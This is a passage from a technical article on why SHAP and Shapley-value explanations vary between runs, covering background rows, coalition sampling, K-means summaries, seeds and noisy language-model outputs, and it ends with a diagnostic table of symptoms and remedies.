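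On Give Me Some Credit, where the model predicts serious payment problems, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. For two thirds of the 9,000 applicants, it changed at least once across the five runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature differed in only 4.4 and 5.9 percent of pairs, respectively.

The budget of 1,024 evaluations covered every coalition of the ten features, so only the background rows differed between runs. Coalition sampling therefore cannot explain the 42.9 percent, and raising the number of coalitions would not improve it.

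Choosing the rows more carefully helped somewhat. "Compress then explain" selects a small set of rows whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. With 100 rows chosen this way, the leading feature still differed in 32.0 percent of pairs.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the training seed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, but on the two large ones the new rows changed them more. A bank with plenty of training data might therefore stabilize its explanations more by using a larger background than by averaging over retrained models, though four datasets are too few to establish this as a rule.

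### More background rows

When the number of rows rose from 100 to 1,600, the share of pairs of runs with a different top three on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49 to 19 percent. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the standard error to a quarter, but this share fell only to about two fifths of its earlier value.

On Diabetes, one of the smaller datasets, using all 313 training rows and all 256 coalitions brought disagreement down to zero because nothing varied between runs. On German Credit, another of the smaller datasets, the top three still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of pairs for the neural models when all 790 training rows were used. Every run used the same rows, so the remaining disagreement most likely came from sampling 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, and a larger coalition budget would help.

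Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, isolated the effect of the background rows differently. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained it with DeepExplainer, which works back through the network instead of sampling coalitions. They drew 100 different backgrounds of each size. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. The median was 13, compared with the 10 expected under the usual 1/K rule.

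They also ranked the 21 variables by their total importance over 13,476 patients. With 1,000 rows, the rankings from two backgrounds overlapped more in the top and bottom quarters (averages of 0.94 and 0.99) than in the two middle quarters (0.86 and 0.91). Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks moderately important variables less reliably. The lower overlap may come partly from the measure, since variables can move out of a middle quarter in either direction but out of the top quarter only by moving down.

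Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one GPU for a single run on Give Me Some Credit with 9,000 applicants and 100 rows. At that rate, 1,600 rows would take about 16 days. Computing time is no obstacle for a single disputed decision, because 1,024 coalitions with 1,600 rows require about 1.6 million model calls.

The SHAP library keeps only 100 rows by default, so a user who passes 1,600 also has to raise the masker's max_samples setting. The masker for Partition SHAP has the same limit. Since version 0.52.0, SHAP has logged a message when it drops rows, but Python does not display messages at that level by default.

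### Stable scores from a K-means background

K-means clustering is a popular way to shrink the background. It replaces the data with a few cluster centers, and the SHAP library then rounds each coordinate to the nearest value that occurs in the data. The resulting rows may not resemble any real case.

Hwang and colleagues found that K-means backgrounds made reruns agree much more closely. They then compared each run with a reference explanation that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89 percent of comparisons when the background came from K-means, 16 percent when it came from compress then explain, and 6 percent when it was random rows. Across the model types, the Euclidean distance from the reference was roughly three to eight times as large with K-means as with random rows.

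The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because the model outputs implied by its two sets of scores matched up to rounding. For the neural models, Hwang and colleagues produced the reference in a separate run, and the implied outputs differed by up to 0.22, so some of the distance may not be due to the background.

The four-feature example shows how such a steady error arises. With a single cluster center, the average of c, 0.2, rounds to 0, so every run returns 5, 2, 3 and 1 for A to D, although the full data give 5.2, 2.2, 2.4 and 1.2. With two centers, one for each value of c, Kernel SHAP gets the exact scores because it weights the centers by cluster size. The permutation explainer uses the same centers without weights, so it would treat c as 1 in half the data and return 5.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which puts B above C. An analyst who gave both explainers the same K-means background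 could easily mistake this difference for sampling error.

A summarized background is acceptable if the report states that the scores refer to it. If the scores are meant to refer to the whole dataset, random rows are safer, and their error is at least visible in reruns.

### Confident predictions

A model's confidence in a prediction does not reliably indicate whether the explanation is stable. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions had less stable ones for several types of model. One possible reason is that scores close to zero are also close to each other, so small changes reorder them, but the study did not measure the gaps between scores within individual explanations.

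The model's prediction for Alice, the rejected applicant from the beginning, was confident, with a 0.94 probability of bad credit. Yet her credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh over the five runs, and no feature ranked in the top three in four or more runs. Three features did for the median applicant in the same dataset, German Credit, so Alice is an extreme example. Both the rows and the coalitions varied in that dataset, so her case alone does not show which of the two changed her rankings.

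### Feature selection with hundreds of features

L1 selection, which sets the weakest scores to zero, adds another source of variation. Hwang and colleagues tested it on a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, using 1,024 coalitions and keeping ten features per explanation. The leading feature differed in 34 to 38 percent of pairs of runs, and the top three differed in 78 to 84 percent. Two runs typically shared only about five of their ten selected features. In 64 to 78 percent of the cases where the top three differed, one run's top three included a feature that was not among the other run's ten.

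The remedy here is nearly the opposite of the one for Give Me Some Credit. With 278 features, there are 556 coalitions of sizes 1 and 277. Only about 166 of 1,024 random draws would fall among them, so the library's rule would leave even this first layer incomplete. Coalition sampling is probably a major source of the disagreement, although the experiment also varied the rows and did not separate the two effects. Switching selection off would show whether the features selected in only some runs have scores close to the cutoff, and a larger budget would then reduce the scatter.

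### Checking that a seed controls what it should

All of these tests assume that the software lets an analyst fix one source of variation while changing another. The seed that Hwang and colleagues set for Kernel SHAP did not control its coalition sampling. According to ModelOriented, the R package kernelshap had the reverse problem before version 0.9.1 of September 2025. Its seed did not control the random choice of background rows, so two runs with the same seed could use different rows.

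Two quick checks reveal most such problems. Scores should be identical across runs with the same seed and should differ when the seed changes, unless the method evaluates every coalition it needs on fixed rows or a single pair of orderings already gives exact scores. The most reliable way to control the background is to draw the rows once, save them to a file and pass that file to every run.

### When the model's output is random

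A language model that gives different answers to the same prompt makes every coalition evaluation noisy. In *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023) write each evaluation as v(S) plus a random error. If the average error is the same for every coalition, it cancels in each marginal contribution, so the noise adds variance but no bias. If the average error depends on the coalition, it also shifts the Shapley values being estimated.

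The noise can exceed the variation from sampling coalitions. Heese and colleagues used a linear regression with twelve features and took its R² as the value function. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 contributed at least four times as much variance to each feature's marginal contributions as the choice of coalition did. Marginal contributions in a linear model vary little between coalitions, so the comparison favors noise, but it shows that estimating coalition variance alone can badly understate the error.

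How much noise reaches a score depends on how the method combines its evaluations. Let η² be the variance of the error in one evaluation. With four features, and a single evaluation of each coalition, the noise adds the following variance to every score:

| Method | Evaluations | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering and its reverse | 8 | η² |
| Partition SHAP on (AB)(CD) | 12 | η²/2 |
| All coalitions (exact calculation or Kernel SHAP) | 16 | η²/3 |

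D's score now varies too, although one permutation pair gets it exactly right when there is no noise. Partition SHAP's scores are no longer perfectly repeatable, as in the study of text detectors. Raising max_evals after a complete run does not help, because the recursion has no more coalitions to evaluate.

Noise in the values of the empty and full coalitions matters most. Both values have a weight of 1/d in every feature's score, and software often evaluates them once and reuses the result. If the full coalition's value is 2 too high in the four-feature example, every score is 0.5 too high, even for a feature the model does not use. Sampling more orderings does not correct this. In Kernel SHAP, these two values determine the sum of the scores, so Covert and Lee calculate the averages for these two coalitions first when they adapt the method to random outcomes.

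For the other coalitions, it is usually better to evaluate new ones than to repeat old ones. Suppose an analyst samples n orderings and calls the model m times for each coalition. If a feature's contribution has variance σ² without noise, the variance of its score is

(σ² + 2η²/m) / n

The number of calls is proportional to n × m, so for a fixed number of calls, the variance is proportional to mσ² + 2η², which is lowest when m is 1. In experiments with two methods that explain a model's behavior over a whole dataset, Covert and Lee also found that drawing a new random outcome with each coalition converged much faster than first averaging many outcomes for each coalition.

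### Averaging repeated answers or storing them

The advice changes when there are few enough features to evaluate every coalition. The analyst can then either query the model again each time a coalition's value is needed or store the first output and reuse it. Only reusing stored outputs guarantees that the scores add up to the total.

According to Naudot and colleagues, symmetry and the null player axiom hold only in a limited sense under new queries. A feature is sure to get zero if the observed outputs are identical with and without it. When answers are random, the outputs rarely match, so a feature the model ignores usually gets a small nonzero score. Its average score over many runs is zero only if the average error is the same for every coalition.

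If the analyst stores a single answer per coalition, reruns that share the stored answers agree perfectly, but in the four-feature example each score keeps an error with variance η²/3, however many orderings the analyst adds. It is better to query each coalition several times and store the average. With four features, querying the model afresh for each score takes 64 calls and leaves a noise variance of η²/3. Using the same 64 calls to get four answers per coalition and storing their averages reduces the variance to η²/12, and the scores add up to the difference between the stored values of the full and the empty coalition.

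Naudot and colleagues compared stored and fresh answers from GPT-4.1 mini on the task of naming a disease from a list of symptoms. Of the three shortcuts they tested, storing answers produced scores that matched those from fresh queries most consistently. This does not show which version was more accurate, because the scores they used as the standard came from a single noisy calculation.

Averaging suits questions about how the model usually behaves. To explain one particular answer, it makes more sense to fix that answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it under each coalition. This removes the noise from generating new text, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar approach to value nine sources of training data. It generates 16 responses per prompt once,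 with fixed seeds, and scores those same responses under all 512 coalitions.

### Repeated runs with three tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to the tools a language model can call, such as a calculator or a stock price service. A coalition's value is the similarity between the model's answer with only those tools and its answer with all of them. To test consistency, Horovicz ran the method three times on nine prompts with three tools. The average cosine similarity between the score vectors was 0.945, and the expected tool always ranked first. Horovicz concludes that sampling coalitions gives stable estimates.

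The experiment hardly tests that. Three tools form only eight coalitions. The method always evaluates the full set and the three sets with one tool missing, and at the chosen setting it draws two more at random from the other four. Two extra evaluations would have covered all eight and made sampling unnecessary. Some of the variation must also come from randomness in the model's answers, and the three runs do not separate the two sources.

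Cosine similarity can also stay high when scores change considerably, because it ignores their overall size and a single dominant score keeps it high. The calculator's score for one arithmetic prompt ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 over the three runs. Two of the four-pair runs shown earlier for the four-feature example, with scores of (4.5, 3, 2.5, 1) and (3.75, 2.25, 4, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.954, although A has the highest score in the first and C in the second. The prompts were also easy, since each had one obviously relevant tool. The test therefore does not show how stable the scores would be for an agent with twenty tools, several of which contribute to the answer.

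The value function may also add a small bias. If the software compares the full set's answer with itself, the similarity is exactly 1, while a second answer from the same tools might score only 0.9. The full set's value is then 0.1 too high, and with three tools, each tool's Shapley value rises by a third of that, whether or not the model used the tool. The average error therefore depends on the coalition. Generating a separate reference answer and scoring new answers from the full set against it would avoid the problem.

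### Diagnostic table

| Symptom | Likely source | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores vary with the model and rows fixed | Coalition sampling | Use four times the budget; the standard error should halve | Larger budget, paired sampling or exact calculation |
| Scores vary although the run covers every coalition | Background rows | Save the rows and rerun; the scores should now be identical | More rows, or one saved set named in the report |
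| Adding background rows changes nothing | Software reduces the table to 100 rows | Check how many rows the masker holds | Raise max_samples |
| Runs agree with each other but not with the full background | K-means or another summary | Explain a few inputs with a large random background | Random rows, or a statement that the scores refer to the summary |
| Features move between zero and an ordinary score | L1 selection | Switch selection off | Leave it off and raise the budget |
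| Partition SHAP is stable but disagrees with permutation sampling | Tree or early stopping | Double max_evals, then change the tree | Finish the run and report the tree, or use a masker without clustering |
| Runs with the same seed differ | Seed does not control everything, or the model is random | Send one masked input to the model twice | Save the rows and coalitions; average the outputs if the model is random |
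| Scores do not add up to the total | New model answers for each score | Store one value per coalition and recalculate | Store the average of several answers |
| Scores barely move but ranks change | Near-ties | Compare the gap with its standard error | Report the features as tied |
| Scores change only after retraining | The model | Explain the saved old model again | Report a change in the model, not an error in the estimate |
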